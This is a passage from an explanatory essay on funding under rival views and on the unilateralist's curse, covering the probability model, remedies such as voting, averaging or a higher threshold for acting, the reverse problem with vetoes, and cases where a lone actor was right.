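If the table's columns stood for two groups of beneficiaries instead of two views, the funder might not need a hedge. A would be worth 3 − 2 = +1 in total and B would be worth −1 + 3 = +2, so either would beat doing nothing. Nicolas Mace pointed out in a comment that, in general, if a mixture is good for every group even in the worst case, and effects on different groups can be added, then at least one programme in the mixture is good in total on its own. St Jules agreed but replied that hedging is still useful if the effects have no common scale, or if two programmes depend on the same unknown in opposite ways, as A and B do when the columns are rival views.

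Even a successful hedge may not be better than the other options. On the first view, the equal split yields 1 unit and A alone yields 3, so maximality still permits A alone, and by the same reasoning B alone. A third programme that yielded 1.2 on both views would be better than the equal split whichever view was right. Someone with a single probability for the first view would have no reason to split, and would put everything on A if that probability was above 5/9 and everything on B if it was below. St Jules prefers mixtures that are better than doing nothing on every view, but calls this a personal preference and admits that consequentialists have no obvious reason to treat doing nothing as special.

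To hedge well, funders also need to know what others are funding, because the outcome depends on their combined spending. If other funders have put $90 million into A and $10 million into B, their combined spending does harm on the second view. A newcomer who splits $60 million equally leaves A with 75% of the total, which is still too much. Giving all $60 million to B lowers A's share to 56% and makes the total positive on both views.

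### When the most optimistic actor decides

The *unilateralist's curse* arises when any one of several actors can start something that affects them all, because the most optimistic one then decides whether it happens. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphur. Nineteen conclude that it would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead.

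Nobody has to be selfish or biased for this to happen. In the model, every actor wants what is best for everyone and estimates the project's value with a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low. If the true value is V and each of N actors goes ahead when their own estimate is positive, the chance that somebody does is

1 − F(−V)^N

where F(x) is the probability that an actor's error is below x. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that the harmful project goes ahead is 16% with one actor, 58% with five, 82% with ten and 97% with twenty. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to get closer to the truth, but its highest estimate gets further away. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth.

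Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. Thomas Austin did so in 1859, importing a dozen or two for hunting and a "touch of home", and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Solar geoengineering offers a small example. In 2022 Make Sunsets, a two-person American company, launched two weather balloons in Mexico carrying less than 10 grams of sulphur dioxide, according to Popular Science's *Mexico bans solar geoengineering tests after US startup’s unsanctioned ‘science project’*. That is far too little to affect the climate, but in January 2023 the Mexican government announced that it would prohibit all such experiments, which would stop more careful researchers too. The company told TIME it was cancelling its Mexican launches. It could still operate elsewhere, and in July 2025 it was the only private actor the EPA knew of that had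 deployed such methods in the United States. A ban in one country leaves the decision to whichever country is most permissive, and The Jakarta Post's *Mexico to ban controversial solar geoengineering* (2023) reported that Mexico planned to seek common ground with other countries. The case fits the model imperfectly because Make Sunsets sells "cooling credits" and so has a financial reason to be optimistic.

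Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that institutions often prevent the curse without anyone thinking about it. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later trials are designed to catch such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where no such check exists, as with new technologies, poorly regulated fields and rare disasters. Advanced AI may involve all three. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that one company can withhold a model for safety reasons while another releases a similar or more capable one for anyone to download.

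People do seem to fall for the unilateralist's curse. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers and judges. Participants often went ahead when their own information made a project look only slightly worthwhile, even though others might have known more. Fear of being solely responsible for a bad result held some of them back, but usually not enough to avoid the curse. This fear helped more when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

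### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*: in such situations, people should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe several ways to do this. For five actors and a project with a true value of −1, the model gives these results:

| How the five decide | Chance that the harmful project goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Anyone who favours it goes ahead | 58% |
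| One of them, chosen in advance, decides for all | 16% |
| They take a majority vote | 3% |
| They average their estimates | 1% |

Sharing estimates works best here but is not always possible. The actors may not know who the others are, and if the question is whether to publish something dangerous, sharing the details may itself do the damage. A vote requires less disclosure, but someone has to decide who takes part. Bostrom and colleagues observe that people who thought a project was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out, so a vote among those who can act may favour the project. There is also a case for including everyone the project would affect.

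Groups have sometimes managed to wait for a joint decision. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming it.

If you can't consult anyone, you can still set a higher standard for acting. Your decision to go ahead makes a difference only if everyone else holds back, and if they all hold back, you have probably overestimated the project. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when the true values of projects vary around zero about as much as the errors in actors' estimates do, each of four actors should go ahead only if their estimate is above 1. This threshold reduces the chance that a project worth −1 goes ahead from 50% to 9%, while a project worth +1 still has a 94% chance of going ahead. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*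 argues that actors who learn from other people's inaction suffer much less from the unilateralist's curse than the naive actors in the basic model.

The same reasoning applies to the running example, where the funder gave the programme a 60% chance of success. Suppose other funders assess it independently and each is right 70% of the time. If one turns it down, the chance of success falls to 39%, which is still above the break-even probability of 1/3. If two turn it down, it falls to 22%, and the first funder should drop it too. But another funder's lack of support is evidence against the programme only if that funder assessed it and doubted it, not if it had never heard of the programme or had run out of money.

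Actors can also improve their own judgement. If ten groups each judge a harmful proposal correctly 90% of the time, the chance that none of them goes ahead is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* supposes that critics inside and outside each group could cut its error rate from 10% to 3%, which would raise that chance to 74%. About a quarter of harmful proposals would still go ahead, so better judgement doesn't replace a joint decision.

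### When anyone can say no

If a project needs everybody's consent, the most pessimistic actor decides, and good projects fail. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse myth of Baldr, a god who may return from the dead if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so he stays dead. The same problem affects treaties that every signatory must ratify and United Nations Security Council resolutions, which any of the five permanent members can veto.

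The two problems lie at opposite ends of one scale. Suppose ten actors consider a project worth −1 and another worth +1, with the same errors as before:

| Approvals needed | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 82% | almost 100% |
| 2 of 10 | 49% | almost 100% |
| 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 99% |
| 9 of 10 | almost 0% | 51% |
| 10 of 10 | almost 0% | 18% |

A majority rule does well on both projects because it depends on the middle opinions, not the extremes. Under unanimity, someone who wants a project approved has to convince whoever is least inclined to accept it, as *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent* (2024) shows in a formal model. The remedy for individuals is also reversed, so a person about to veto something everyone else supports should suspect that their own estimate of its value is too low.

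Laboratory evidence suggests that vetoes can both help and harm groups. In experiments reported by Sauermann (2014), groups that decided by unanimity contributed significantly less to a public good than groups that decided by majority. But in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2023) studied bargaining in which waiting could make the prize larger. In theory, people can settle too early under majority rule but never under unanimity, and their experiment supported this. A veto is therefore more useful when the main danger is acting too soon than when a growing risk makes delay harmful.

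### When the minority is right

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of the colleagues who had access to them presumably thought that a leak would be wrong, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. *The unilateralist’s curse is mostly good* adds other examples of people who defied those around them, such as Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape. It argues that loyalty, punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already discourage people from acting alone, and that a general norm of deference would discourage them further.

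Bostrom and colleagues accept that such a norm might not have improved history. They suggest that people may be more likely to remember lone actors who succeeded than those who failed. They also argue that the curse could be a real bias and still have done good in the past by offsetting excessive respect for authority. If so, the right amount of deference depends on how strong the two biases are in a given field, and nobody has measured this in any field.

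A majority deserves less deference when the model's assumptions don't hold. In the model, the actors share a goal, but many of Ellsberg's colleagues had taken part in the policy that the papers would discredit. The actors also make independent errors. If all ten took their opinion from one expert, a vote among them would approve the harmful project 16% of the time, as often as a single actor would. Finally, the actors are equally well informed, whereas a real minority may know something that the others don't. In that case, it would help to show the others the evidence before the vote rather than simply count opinions.

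People can defer to a group in action without agreeing with it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". If people also adjust their opinions to match the group's, later votes will reflect fewer independent estimates and be less reliable.

Acting alone is easiest to defend when the possible harm is small and reversible, or falls mainly on the person who acts. Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century doctor whose colleagues largely rejected his ideas, could introduce hand-washing in one maternity clinic, count the deaths and stop if they rose. Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859, had no way to recall them once they had spread.
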